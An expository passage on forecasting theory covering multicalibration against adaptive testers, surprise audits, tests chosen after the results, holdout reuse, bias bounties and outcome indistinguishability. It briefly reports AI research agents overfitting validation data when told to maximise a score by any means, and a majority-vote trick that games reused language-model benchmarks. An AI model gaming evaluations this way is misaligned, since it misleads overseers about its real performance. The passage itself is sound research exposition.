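Suppose Sceptic announces a plan to buy one ticket if the forecast is below 0.5 and sell one otherwise. The number of tickets bought jumps from $+1$ to $-1$ without passing through zero, so none of the three cases applies. If Reality sees the forecast and follows the 50 percent rule from the first section, Sceptic gains at least 0.5 in every round. Vovk and Shafer show that Sceptic can double the capital each round by staking more as the winnings grow.

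Randomising between neighbouring forecasts removes nearly all of this gain, as it did in Foster and Hart's procedure. If the forecaster says 0.49 or 0.50 with equal probability and Reality chooses the weather before the draw, Sceptic's expected gain is only 0.005, whether it rains or stays dry. Vovk and Shafer use the minimax theorem to prove that, for any bounded bet and any positive tolerance, the forecaster has a distribution that keeps Sceptic's expected gain below that tolerance, rain or dry. This holds however sharply the bet changes with the forecast. By halving the tolerance each round, the forecaster can keep the total expected gain as small as desired, even over infinitely many rounds.

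*Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) derives the randomised result from the continuous one. The forecaster replaces the bet's value at each forecast with a weighted average of its values at nearby forecasts. The averaged bet is continuous, so at some forecast it gains almost nothing. The forecaster then draws at random from the nearby forecasts that went into that average, using the weights as probabilities. For a yes-or-no outcome, the forecaster needs only two forecasts to draw from, and they can be as close together as the forecaster likes.

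The possible forecasts do have to get closer together as the game goes on. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, considers a forecaster whose possible forecasts always stay at least $\Delta$ apart. Reality keeps it dry if the announced distribution puts more than half its probability above 0.5, and makes it rain otherwise. Then, for either the forecasts above 0.5 or the rest, the error per round keeps returning to about $\Delta/4$ or more, however long the game lasts. For forecasts in whole percentages, that is 0.0025 per round, or 25 over 10,000 rounds. The bound for five testers is 303, so a forecaster can round to whole percentages in a game of that length without much harm.

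### Testers in place of tests

The betting argument bounds one total bias for each tester. Multicalibration is a stronger requirement because it also separates the rounds by forecast value. Its theorems can also cover tests that change from round to round if we change what counts as the context.

Let $h_{k,t}$ be tester $k$'s verdict on round $t$, which is 1 to pick the round and 0 to leave it out. Before the forecast, attach all the verdicts to the context:

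$$z_t=(x_t,\;h_{1,t},\;h_{2,t},\;\dots,\;h_{K,t}).$$

Now define $K$ groups by $g_k(z_t)=h_{k,t}$. Each function $g_k$ reads off the same entry of the context in every round, so the class of groups is fixed and finite. It consists of "rounds picked by tester 1", "rounds picked by tester 2" and so on. The verdicts change from round to round, but they are now part of the context, and the theorems already allow an adversary to adapt the contexts to everything that has happened so far, even in coordination with the testers.

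So the bound from the previous section applies, with the number of testers in place of the number of tests. For five testers, 20 buckets and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 0.065 per round for the worst combination of tester and bucket.

The bound doesn't depend on how many tests the testers can choose from. Suppose one tester picks from a million tests in every round. Over 10,000 rounds there are $10^{60{,}000}$ possible sequences of choices. If the forecaster listed each sequence as a separate test, the bound would be about 10.5 per round, which is useless because the error per round can never exceed 1. The forecaster avoids this because it only has to respond to the choices the tester announces, not prepare for every choice the tester might have made.

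Verdicts can also depend on the forecast. For example, a tester who wants to pick a round only if the forecast is below 0.1 can submit a table with one verdict for each forecast bucket. According to *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration*, the existing algorithms handle such groups at the same rates, along with verdicts between 0 and 1.

The guarantee covers each tester's whole record, which may mix several tests. Suppose a tester picks the east-wind days among the first five and the west-wind days among the last five, in the ten days of invented weather from the first section. The bias is $-0.6$ on the first set and $+1.0$ on the second, so the tester's total is only $+0.4$. An overseer who wants a separate bound for each test should give each one its own tester. The forecaster can reserve 1,000 places for testers at the start, with a verdict of 0 in each empty place, and each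 new test can take the next free one. Reserving these places raises the bound from 0.065 to 0.092.

A guarantee for a fixed class of tests does not necessarily cover a tester who switches between its members. Suppose the bias on test A is $+100$ in the first half of the year and $-100$ in the second, while the bias on test B is $-100$ and then $+100$. Over the whole year both tests have zero bias, but a tester who uses A until July and B afterwards finds a bias of $+200$. To cover that tester, the forecaster has to keep track of the tester's own record, as the forecaster with $K$ accounts or $K$ groups does.

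### Which algorithms can do this

The reduction needs a forecaster that uses each test only through its value in the current round. The algorithm in *Online Multivalid Learning* qualifies because it uses only the current verdicts and a running bias for each tester and bucket, never what a tester would have decided about another context. The May 2026 algorithm of Huang and colleagues also qualifies, since a group enters the update only as the factor $g(x_t)$. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) extends this kind of guarantee to forecasts of many quantities at once. It allows any set of contexts and an adversary who adapts to the past, so the verdicts can be included in the context there as well.

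All of these methods go through the tests one at a time. In *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, Garg, Jung and colleagues avoid this by building their forecaster on a no-regret learner for the class, which does nearly as well over the whole run as the best single function in the class. The second algorithm of Ghuge and colleagues calls an optimiser in every round to search the class for the function with the largest error so far.

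Methods like these may not work when the tests change, for two reasons. First, the optimiser searches the past record by evaluating each candidate on every earlier context, which it can't do if the tester announces only today's verdict. Second, the guarantees apply to functions that stay the same throughout, and the tester who switched from A to B in July was not using any single function in the class.

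*Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) uses a test that changes every round to control a fixed class of tests. After seeing the context, an online learner for the class proposes a test for the current round. The forecaster then chooses its forecast by the same kind of rule as in the three cases, so that a bet combining this test with a second one gains nothing. The second test checks whether the errors correlate with the forecasts themselves. The learner's proposals would have gained almost as much as the best fixed member of the class, so if they gain little, no fixed member can have gained much. The forecaster therefore needs only one learner instead of a long list of tests. But the guarantee is again for fixed members of the class, and an outside tester who switches between them could still find a large bias.

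### What counts as announcing a test

A simple example shows that committing to a test before the forecast does not help the forecaster at all if the tester keeps the test hidden, even though such a test cannot react to the forecast.

Suppose each round's outcome is a fair coin toss made before the forecast, and only the tester sees the result. There are two tests, "the outcome is 1" and "the outcome is 0". Before the forecast, the tester writes down which test selects the current round and seals the note in an envelope.

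Whatever the forecast $p_t$, the outcome is 1 with probability one half. The first test then picks the round and records an error of $1-p_t$. Otherwise the second test picks it and records $-p_t$. The expected biases after $T$ rounds are therefore

$$\mathbb E[B_1]=\tfrac12\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E[1-p_t],\qquad \mathbb E[B_0]=-\tfrac12\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E[p_t].$$

The two biases differ by exactly $T/2$, so at least one of them must be $T/4$ or more in size, which is 2,500 over 10,000 rounds. If the tester had announced the verdicts, the betting argument would have limited both biases to 235. No forecasting procedure, randomised or not, can avoid a bias of at least 2,500, because the forecaster gets no information about the coin.

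The forecaster may even know from the start that these are the two tests, but it does not know their values in the current round. This problem cannot arise in the standard theorems, because a group is a function of the context and perhaps the forecast, so the forecaster can always work out whether a round belongs to it. Vovk and Shafer put the same condition on Sceptic's announcements. When Sceptic announces a bet, the bet may depend on the forecast but on nothing else that is still unknown.

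Suppose the tester now opens the envelope before each forecast. If the note shows that the first test selects this round, the outcome must be 1, and a forecaster who understands the note forecasts 1 and makes no error. One who doesn't will still soon learn from the running biases to forecast high in rounds that the first test selects. Announcing the test gives the forecaster whatever private information the tester used to choose it.

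### Surprise audits

Overseers often want audits to be a surprise, and whether a guarantee still holds then depends on what information the forecaster lacks. It can hold even if the audit is a complete surprise until just before the forecast. For example, the overseer of the software forecaster might decide on Wednesday morning to examine changes to the login page. Both arguments in this section apply if the overseer attaches this decision to each change before the forecaster receives it, even though nobody could have predicted the decision on Tuesday.

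The overseer can also publish 100 tests at the start and keep secret which one will count. The bound for a fixed class limits the largest bias across all 100 tests, so it covers the secret one. This works only if the forecaster can evaluate all 100 tests in every round and the overseer uses the same one for the whole run.

The overseer could also choose audits by lottery, auditing each change with probability 10 percent based on a fresh random draw that the forecaster never sees. The bias on the audited changes is then, on average, a tenth of the bias on all changes. Over 10,000 changes, the random selection adds an error with a standard deviation of at most 30. A forecaster with a small overall bias will therefore also have a small bias on the audited changes, apart from this random error.

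The draw must also stay hidden from anyone who influences the outcomes. Suppose the programmers find out which 1,000 changes will be audited and take more care with them, so that 2 percent of these break something instead of the usual 5 percent. If a forecaster without this information predicts 5 percent for each change, its forecasts imply 50 failures in the audit, but only 20 occur. This is a milder form of the coin example with the dependence reversed, since the outcomes here depend on the hidden test.

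The difficult case is a secret audit that uses information the forecaster doesn't have. Suppose 500 of 10,000 changes break something and the forecaster gives each change a 5 percent chance of doing so, which is correct on average. Before the forecasts are made, the overseer's private scanner flags 400 changes, 200 of which break something. The forecasts imply 20 failures among those 400, so the bias is 180. If the forecaster had seen the flags in time, it could have kept the bias to 33, by the bound for a tester who picks 400 rounds. With the flags hidden, no theorem rules out a bias of 180. The overseer can conclude from this result that the scanner's flags would improve the forecasts, but not that the forecaster handled its own information badly.

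## What happens when the test is chosen after the results are in?

The guarantee still covers a test chosen after the results are in, provided the test belongs to the class that the forecaster guarded against. But if the tester may pick any set of rounds, every forecaster, even one that knows the exact probability of each outcome, will fail some test.

### A thousand coin flips

Suppose someone flips a fair coin 1,000 times, with heads as outcome 1, and the forecaster says 0.5 before every flip. Nobody could forecast the coin better. Each head that a test picks adds 0.5 to the bias, and each tail it picks subtracts 0.5.

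For a single test announced in advance, "all rounds", the bias is zero on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000}/2$, or about 16.

Next, suppose the tester writes down 1,000 tests before the first flip, runs them all and reports the worst. However much the tests overlap, the largest of $K$ biases has an average size of at most

$$\frac{\sqrt T}{2}\sqrt{2\ln(2K)},$$

which is about 62 for 1,000 tests.

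Finally, suppose the tester waits until the flips are over and then picks "the rounds where the outcome was 1". There are about 500 of them, and the forecast was 0.5 too low on each, so the bias is about 250.

| Test | Size of the bias |
|---|---|
| "all rounds", announced in advance | about 16 (one standard deviation) |
| the worst of 1,000 fixed tests | at most about 62 on average |
| the worst of a million fixed tests | at most about 85 on average |
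| "the outcome was 1", chosen afterwards | about 250 |

The forecasts are the same in every row. What changes is how many tests the tester could have ended up with.

### Late picks from a promised class

The figure of 62 holds even if the tester looks at all the results before choosing one of the 1,000 tests, because it bounds the largest bias among them. The multicalibration error is likewise a maximum over the class $G$, taken after the last round. If that maximum is small, so is the error on every member of $G$, including one the overseer thinks of a week later. Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues also define the error as the worst over the whole class at the end of the game in *Complexity-Based Approach to Calibration with Checking Rules*.

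A separate guarantee for each test would be too weak if the tester chooses after seeing the results. Each of the 1,000 fixed tests has a bias within 31 about 95 percent of the time, so up to 50 of them can be expected to have a larger bias in a given run, and the tester can choose one of those.

This helps the overseer who spent a week with the log of software changes and came up with a test for late-night changes to the payment code. Suppose the log records 20 yes-or-no facts about each change, such as whether it touches the payment code and whether it came in at night. Each group is defined by requiring, excluding or ignoring each fact, so there are $3^{20}$ groups, or about 3.5 billion, including the one the overseer tests. If the forecaster guards against all of them from the first round, the overseer can pick whichever group looks worst in the log, and the bound still applies. For 20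 buckets and 10,000 rounds, the formula from *Online Multivalid Learning* gives a bound of 0.14 per round, compared with 0.081 for 100 tests. That is still too weak to be informative about a group of 100 changes, but it would be just as weak if the overseer had picked the group in January.

The bound covers even groups that nobody manages to find. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) study classifiers that should treat a large class of subgroups alike. They prove that checking whether a classifier treats any of these subgroups differently is as hard as a well-known learning problem, which is intractable in the worst case even for simple classes of subgroups.

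The tester may also decide afterwards when to switch from one test to another, and the class can include these switches. With 1,000 tests and one switch, there are about a billion combinations of first test, second test and switching date, and the bound for the coin flips rises from 62 to about 103. Foster and colleagues count rules that change over time in this way, and show that a suitable forecaster exists for rules that depend only on the forecast, as long as the number of changes as a share of the rounds tends to zero.

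### Late picks from every set of rounds

There are $2^{1000}$ ways to pick rounds from 1,000 flips. For that many tests, the formula gives a bound of 589, which is useless because the bias here cannot exceed 500.

Perhaps a cleverer forecaster could bring the 250 down? It cannot, for the same reason as with the sealed envelope in the previous section. Let $B_1$ be the bias on the rounds where the outcome was 1 and $B_0$ the bias on the rest. No errors cancel within either set, so with a fair coin the sizes of the two biases add up to $T/2$ in expectation, whatever the forecasts. The larger of the two is at least half the sum, so

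$$\mathbb E\big[\max(|B_1|,|B_0|)\big]\ \ge\ \frac T4 .$$

For 1,000 flips this is 250, which the forecaster who always says 0.5 very nearly achieves. As with the envelope, the forecaster has to commit without knowing the outcome, but here the tester learns it late instead of knowing it early and hiding it.

The lower bound is smaller when outcomes are easier to predict, but it is still large. Suppose each software change has a 5 percent chance of breaking something. If we replace the equal weights in the last step with $1-q$ for $|B_1|$ and $q$ for $|B_0|$, where $q$ is the chance of outcome 1, we get a lower bound of $q(1-q)T$, which is 475 for 10,000 changes. The test that reaches this bound selects the changes that broke something. There are about 500 of them, and an honest forecaster gave each a 5 percent chance of doing so.

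Foster and colleagues write that "there is no hope" if checking rules can be arbitrary, because someone can tailor a rule to the sequence that occurred. Kearns and colleagues limit their subgroups to a structured class for the same reason. Without that limit, anyone could accuse an imperfect classifier of being unfair to the group "defined ex-post as the set of individuals it misclassified". Even a perfect forecaster fails a test of this kind, so failing it is no evidence against a forecaster.

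No promised class can contain the rule "the outcome was 1", even though it is very short. Like the tests in the envelope, the rule depends on the current outcome, so the forecaster cannot evaluate it in time. The tester could restate it as a list of round numbers, which the forecaster can evaluate, but the class would then need a list for every possible sequence of outcomes, which means all $2^{1000}$ sets of round numbers.

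### Tests suggested by the data

Overseers often notice a pattern in the results that makes some sense but that nobody had listed as a test beforehand, and they want to know whether it is real. They rarely propose a test like "the rounds where the forecaster was wrong".

When the test is chosen after the results are in, luck alone can produce a strong pattern. Suppose each of the 1,000 flips comes with 1,000 yes-or-no labels that have nothing to do with the coin. For each label, the tester notes whether the bias is higher on the flips that have it or on the flips that don't. The tester then builds a final test that picks the flips on the higher side for more than half of the labels. This test picks about 500 flips, and about 79 percent of them are heads, so its bias is about 144.

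It works because each flip slightly influences the comparisons it takes part in. A flip that landed heads is on the higher side for about 51.3 percent of the labels, and that small excess adds up over 1,000 labels. The tester ran only 1,001 tests, yet the bias is more than twice 62, the bound for the worst of 1,000 fixed tests. Each of the $2^{1000}$ possible outcomes of the comparisons leads to its own final test, so the tester in effect chose from a huge class.

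The simplest remedy is to repeat the test on fresh data. On the next 1,000 flips, with new labels, the same voting rule has a typical bias of about 11, as any fixed test of 500 flips would. If the overseer's payment-code pattern also appears in changes that weren't used to find it, it is probably real.

This check assumes that the new records come from the same source as the old ones, but the online theorems don't require that. A team of programmers, unlike a coin, may change from one week to the next, so a pattern that was real in May can be gone by June. The overseer can still announce the test for June, and the guarantee for announced tests holds even if the programmers have changed.

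### Using the same records again

Fresh data runs out quickly if every new idea needs its own, so analysts set aside a holdout, a batch of records used only for checking, and reuse it many times. Adaptive data analysis studies how many times they can do this. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) started this line of work. An analyst has $n$ records drawn independently from an unknown distribution and asks for the average of one function after another, such as the error of a forecast on some group. A good answer is close to the average over the whole distribution, which may differ from the average over the $n$ records.

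If the analyst fixes all $m$ questions in advance, about $\ln m/\tau^2$ records are enough to answer every one to within $\tau$. If each question may depend on earlier answers, the safe approach is to use fresh records for each one, which takes about $m/\tau^2$ records in total. Reusing one set of records and reporting exact averages also requires a number of records that grows in proportion to $m$, because of strategies like the vote over labels.

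Adding random noise to each answer does much better. Lyu and Talwar (2024), in *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry*, give the number of records needed with Gaussian noise as about $\sqrt m/\tau^2$. For answers to within 0.05, ignoring constants, the three formulas give:

| Questions | Fixed in advance | Adaptive, fresh records each time | Adaptive, same records with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,800 | 40,000 | 4,000 |
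| 10,000 | 3,700 | 4 million | 40,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,500 | 400 million | 400,000 |

The noise works by hiding the influence of any single record. If whoever holds the records in the label example adds noise with a standard deviation of 50 to each comparison, a single label hardly affects which side looks higher, and the bias of the final vote drops from 144 to about 48. The technique comes from differential privacy, which requires that changing one person's record barely changes the probability of any answer. Dwork and colleagues proved that when an analyst uses such answers to choose a function, the function's average on the records is nearly the same as its average over the whole distribution.

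With $n$ records, an efficient method can answer about $n^2$ adaptive questions. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, proved under a standard hardness assumption that no efficient method can do better. Slower methods can answer far more if the number of possible records is not too large.

The noise also has to be truly random if the analyst has unlimited computing power, as Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues proved in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (2026). If the answers follow a fixed procedure, such an analyst can simulate it on every possible set of records and ask questions whose answers each rule out a good share of those sets. After about $n\log n$ questions, the analyst knows the records and can ask about a function that equals 1 on them and 0 elsewhere. Its average is 1 on the sample but at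 most 0.05 on the true distribution, which the proof spreads over $20n$ records. The deterministic forecaster in the first section had a similar problem, because its opponent could also work out every move in advance. Cohen and colleagues show that pseudorandom noise is enough against an analyst with realistic computing power.

Another way to protect the records is to reveal less about them. If the analyst's next question depends on the holdout only through $k$ bits of earlier answers, there are at most $2^k$ possibilities for that question, and the argument for a fixed list of $2^k$ questions applies. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, base one of their two methods on this idea. The method gives yes-or-no answers and relies on nearly all of them being the same, since a long run of identical answers takes few bits to describe.

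Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, apply the idea to AI agents that do machine-learning research. The agent submits models and learns only whether each one beats the best so far. With 50 submissions and seven improvements, about 14 million sequences of answers are possible. In that case, 5,000 records are enough to estimate the last model's accuracy to within 4.7 percentage points.

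An analysis of more than a hundred data-science competitions on the website Kaggle found that scores on a reused test set usually held up on new data, although Dwork and colleagues had pointed to Kaggle in 2014 as a place where they often did not. Bertran and colleagues found that the one-bit answers did not reduce their agents' performance, which suggests that the agents had not been relying on quirks of the records. But when they gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, 38 of 102 models did over 10 percent better on that data than on the holdout.

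Someone can deliberately exploit a benchmark with much the same trick as the vote over labels. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) submitted random rules for sending each prompt to one of two language models, then combined the rules by majority vote. They used four benchmarks, each covering several tasks. When the benchmark reported only new records in the overall score, the combined rule came first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 49 percent of trials. The share was 95 percent when the benchmark published the task scores of every entry that no earlier entry had matched or beaten on all tasks. An overseer who gets detailed feedback from an old log is in a similar position to someone who sees those task scores, and so has more reason to check a suspicious pattern on data outside the log.

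### Paying people to find bad groups

A test chosen after the results are in may still find a real fault. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposes a way to collect reports of such faults from the public and repair them one at a time. The model's owner invites anyone to look for groups on which the model does badly, much as software companies pay for reports of security bugs.

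A submission is a pair $(g,h)$. The function $g$ picks out a group by its recorded features, and $h$ is a model that is meant to do better on that group than the current model $f$. Requiring $h$ separates faults in $f$ from groups that are simply hard, such as photographs of people whose faces are partly hidden. There is also no genuine submission for the coin flips, because no $h$ predicts them better than 0.5 on any group defined by information available before the toss.

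A calibration fault is easy to put into this form. Suppose that on some group the average outcome exceeds the average forecast by $c$. Let $h$ be the old forecast plus $c$. If the loss is the squared error, it falls on that group by

$$\mathbb E\big[(f-y)^2-(f+c-y)^2\big]=2c\cdot c-c^2=c^2 .$$

The owner checks a submission by estimating on a holdout how much it improves the model's overall loss. This improvement equals $\mu\Delta$, where $\mu$ is the group's share of the records and $\Delta$ is the improvement in average loss within the group. The owner accepts the submission if the estimate is at least $\tfrac34\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target precision.

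The standard way to justify such an estimate is uniform convergence, which means that with enough records, the estimates are close to the truth for every member of a class at once. The class must have limited complexity and be fixed in advance. No such class exists here, because people may submit any group and any model, however complicated, and may design them after seeing the results of earlier submissions.

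Globus-Harris and colleagues count answers instead. The submitters learn about the holdout only through a sequence of acceptances and rejections. The checker stops after about $2/\varepsilon$ acceptances, so with up to $U$ submissions there are at most about $U^{2/\varepsilon}$ such sequences. Each sequence determines what people submit next, so only a limited number of submissions could ever arise, and a holdout of

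$$n\ \ge\ \frac{65\,\ln(2U/\delta)}{\varepsilon^3}$$

records estimates all of them to within $\varepsilon/4$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Every accepted submission then truly improves the overall loss by at least $\varepsilon/2$, and the checker rejects none that would improve it by more than $\varepsilon$.

The number of records needed grows slowly with the number of submissions, but high precision requires many records. For $\varepsilon=0.02$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives 86 million records for a thousand submissions and 142 million for a million. Even with that many records, the checker accepts only estimates of 0.015 or more. If the forecasts are off by 0.3 on a fifth of all changes, correcting them improves the overall loss by $0.2\times0.3^2=0.018$, which should normally pass. The late-night payment changes make up 1 percent of the total, so no model could improve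 the overall loss by more than 0.01 on them. The checker would therefore reject the overseer's submission however bad the forecasts were.

After an acceptance, the new model uses $h$ for inputs in the group $g$ and the old model for all others. The model thus grows into a list of exceptions, with the latest at the top. Since the loss lies between 0 and 1 and each accepted update lowers it by at least $\varepsilon/2$, there can be at most $2/\varepsilon$ updates, or 100 for $\varepsilon=0.02$.

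Because groups can overlap, an update for one group can make the model worse on another. For example, a model submitted for all late-night changes may be better on those changes overall but worse on the ones that touch payment code, where the existing model already had a good forecast. After every update, the owner therefore compares the new model with all earlier versions on each group accepted so far. If an earlier version did better by enough to pass the check, the new model uses that version for the group. These repairs count towards the same limit of $2/\varepsilon$ updates, and they keep the loss on each accepted group within $\varepsilon/\mu$ of the best that any earlier version achieved there.

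A group has no such protection until someone submits it. In an experiment with census data from Oregon, Globus-Harris and colleagues trained a model to predict income and submitted demographic groups one after another. When they added the groups for young and middle-aged people, the error for Native people rose significantly, because that group was not yet on the list. The process may also stop while faults remain if nobody finds them or the data lack the features that would expose them.

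When the class of groups is fixed in advance, the guarantee covers every group in the class, including those nobody thinks to check, but none outside it. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), a learner needs about $1/\varepsilon^3$ records, up to logarithmic factors, to be multicalibrated on every group in a finite list whose length grows polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$. A bounty accepts groups that were not listed in advance, but it repairs only the faults that people submit and gives no guarantee for tests that nobody has submitted yet.

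## What if the tester can inspect the predictor?

A guarantee can cover tests that inspect the predictor, even tests that read its code, as long as the class of tests included the inspection procedure from the start. So far the forecaster has played a repeated game. Now suppose that a developer trains a predictor once and then freezes it, so that it always gives the same forecast for the same context. The cases come independently from one fixed population, not from an adversary, but the tester can now query the predictor or examine its internals.

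### Real outcomes and simulated ones

A predictor $p$ can generate data of its own. Draw a context $x$ from the population, compute the forecast $p(x)$, and toss a coin that lands on 1 with that probability. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, ask whether anyone could tell these simulated outcomes from real ones. (A proposal for AI oversight through debate, which comes up later, uses the same idea.)

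A test here takes a context and an outcome and outputs yes or no. Its advantage is the fraction of yes outputs on real data minus the fraction on simulated data. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests, with tolerance $\varepsilon$, if every test in the class has an advantage between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.

These tests are closely related to the earlier ones. Let $p^*(x)$ be the true probability of outcome 1, which may itself be 0 or 1, and let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if the test answers yes. On real data the chance of a yes is $p^*(x)A(x,1)+(1-p^*(x))A(x,0)$, and on simulated data it is the same expression with $p$ in place of $p^*$. Subtracting one from the other and averaging over contexts gives

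$$\text{advantage}=\mathbb E\big[(p^*(x)-p(x))\,w(x)\big],\qquad w(x)=A(x,1)-A(x,0).$$

The weight $w(x)$ is 1, 0 or $-1$, so the advantage is the average bias per case on a test with that weight. For example, the test "the change touches the payment code and broke something" has weight 1 on payment-code changes and 0 on all others.

If $p=p^*$, every advantage is zero, so a perfect predictor passes every test. In the previous section, even a perfect predictor failed the test "the outcome was 1". Here that test has weight 1 on every case, because the simulated data contain ones too, so it only checks whether the average forecast is right.

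### Four levels of access

Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels by what information the test is given about the predictor. The examples use the software predictor, and each test outputs yes only if the change also broke something.

| Level | What the test receives besides context and outcome | Example of a condition |
|---|---|---|
| No access | nothing | the change touches the payment code |
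| Sample access | the forecast for this case | it touches the payment code and the forecast is below 0.1 |
| Query access | the forecast for any case the test asks about | the forecast would fall by more than 0.1 if someone else had submitted the same change |
| Code access | the predictor's full code | the code contains a special rule for this programmer |

The first level corresponds to multiaccuracy, which requires the average forecast to be close to the frequency of outcome 1 on every group in a class. At the second level, the weight can depend on the forecast as well as the context. This level corresponds to multicalibration, which also separates the cases by forecast value. For both levels, Dwork and colleagues show how to turn a class of groups into a class of tests of similar complexity, and vice versa, with some loss in the tolerance.

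As with the online bounds, rare groups get the weakest protection. If the late-night payment changes are 1 percent of the total and their forecasts are 0.3 too low, the advantage is only 0.003, so the predictor could still satisfy a tolerance of 0.01.

To see how the first two levels differ, suppose every outcome is a fair coin toss and the predictor outputs 0 or 1 for each context, using a table filled in at random. On any large, simple group, the forecasts and outcomes both average about 0.5, so the predictor passes at the first level. It fails at the second level because a test can select the cases with forecast 1, and only about half of those have outcome 1.

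These tests receive one case at a time, but auditors usually look at many together. For tests with query access, Dwork and colleagues bound the advantage on $m$ cases by $m$ times the largest advantage on one case. To keep the advantage on a file of 1,000 cases within 0.1 using this bound, the advantage on any single case must be at most 0.0001.

### A fixed procedure that reacts to the predictor

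The query test in the table picks different cases for different predictors, so nobody can list those cases before training. But the procedure is a short program that takes the predictor as an input, so a developer can put it in the class before training starts. The guarantee then ensures that every procedure in the class has only a small advantage when it runs on the finished predictor. The test "days that follow two dry ones" was fixed in the same way, as a rule chosen in advance rather than a list of days.

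Suppose an overseer reads the finished code, notices that it ignores the time of day, and writes a test for late-night changes. The guarantee covers this test only if the class already contained it, which it may well have, since "late-night changes" is a simple group. If the overseer writes a long program that exploits a peculiarity of the code, the class may not contain it.

Dwork and colleagues make this precise with an idea from cryptography, the "lunchtime attack", in which an attacker has free use of a machine for a while and must then complete the attack without it. The tester may analyse the predictor for any length of time, but must condense its findings into a note of $t$ bits. A fixed test then uses the note, along with each case and its forecast. The $2^t$ possible notes give $2^t$ versions of the test. If the predictor passes all of them at the sample-access level, it passes whichever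 version the analysis leads to.

A 20-bit note gives about a million versions of the test. The amount of training data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests, so adding all of these versions requires little extra data. The previous section counted possible messages in the same way to protect a reused holdout. But if the note is long enough to spell out any 1,000-bit program, the class must contain all of those programs.

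The argument also shows that the extra power of queries comes from letting them depend on the case at hand, as in "what would the forecast be if someone else had submitted this change?" A tester that makes all its queries before it sees the case and keeps only a short note gains nothing over a large enough class of testers with sample access.

### Building a predictor that passes

A predictor that must pass tests of itself sounds circular. Dwork and colleagues avoid the circle by repairing one version after another:

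1. Start with a predictor that says 0.5 for every case.
2. Run every test in the class on the current version. If no advantage is larger than $\varepsilon$ in size, stop.
3. Otherwise, take a test with advantage $\Delta$ and weight $w$, and change each forecast from $p(x)$ to $p(x)+\frac{\Delta}{2}w(x)$, cutting off at 0 and 1. Then return to step 2.

The procedure has to stop because each repair brings the forecasts closer to the true probabilities. It lowers the mean squared distance $\mathbb E[(p^*-p)^2]$ by at least

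$$\Delta\,\mathbb E\big[(p^*-p)\,w\big]-\frac{\Delta^2}{4}\,\mathbb E[w^2]\ \ge\ \Delta^2-\frac{\Delta^2}{4}=\frac34\Delta^2 .$$

The distance is at most $\frac14$ at the start, and each repair reduces it by more than $\frac34\varepsilon^2$, so there can be at most $1/(3\varepsilon^2)$ repairs, or 33 when $\varepsilon=0.1$. This limit doesn't depend on how many tests there are, what they inspect, or how complicated the outcomes are.

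The limit holds even if testers invent some of the tests later. Dwork and colleagues point out that the developer can add new tests, or new information about each case, and continue from the current version. A new test has no guarantee until the developer has added it. But as long as the population stays the same and the developer measures advantages accurately, at most 33 tests can ever force a repair, including those that someone devises after years of studying the code. (Accurate measurement takes fresh records for each round or the methods for reusing a holdout.)

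The number of repairs is modest at every level, but the finished predictor can be large. Let $s$ be the number of logic gates in the largest test.

| Level | Sufficient size for the predictor |
|---|---|
| No access or sample access | $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Query access, up to $q$ queries per test | $s\cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| Code access, test size polynomial in the code's length | $s^{2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}$ |

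At the first two levels, each repair adds two copies of a test, one for each possible outcome, plus a little arithmetic. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the finished predictor is at most about 100 times as large as the largest test.

When the test can query the predictor, each repaired version must contain copies of the previous version to answer those queries. Even if a test makes only one query, the new version may need three copies: one for the forecast being repaired and one for each of the two runs of the test. Tripling the size 33 times gives a predictor about $10^{16}$ times as large as the test.

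The growth is even faster at the code level. If the size of the tests may grow with the square of the code's length, each repair can square the size of the predictor. If the predictor starts at 1,000 gates and its size is squared 33 times, the final gate count has about 26 billion digits. The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but nobody could build one this way.

Giving small tests access to the predictor's code adds little to the size the predictor needs. If the tests' size grows no faster than roughly the square root of the code's length, a predictor of size on the order of $s/\varepsilon^4$ is enough. Such a predictor soon becomes too large for the tests to run, so reading its code helps them less.

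*Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025) restates the code-access result as the existence of "supersimulators", which fool tests larger than themselves. This doesn't contradict known lower bounds, because those apply to claims about every size limit, and the construction is guaranteed to succeed only at some size below its bound.

### Tests that use the predictor's own answers

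Dwork and colleagues give strong evidence that the jump in size between sample access and query access is not a weakness of this construction. They describe outcomes for which any predictor must do an enormous amount of computation to pass a few fast query tests.

In simplified form, each case contains a network of $n$ people and a number $j$. The outcome is a yes-or-no fact about how many cliques of size $j$ the network has, where a clique is a set of people who all know one another. All known methods for counting large cliques are very slow. There is a shortcut, however, for anyone who can already count cliques of size $j-1$. For each person $v$, count the cliques of size $j-1$ among that person's acquaintances $G_v$, and add up the results. The sum includes every clique of size $j$ exactly $j$ times, once for each member:

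$$j\cdot C_j(G)=\sum_{v}C_{j-1}(G_v).$$

If four people all know one another, for example, each has three acquaintances, who form three pairs. The sum over the four people is 12, and dividing by 3 gives the four cliques of size three.

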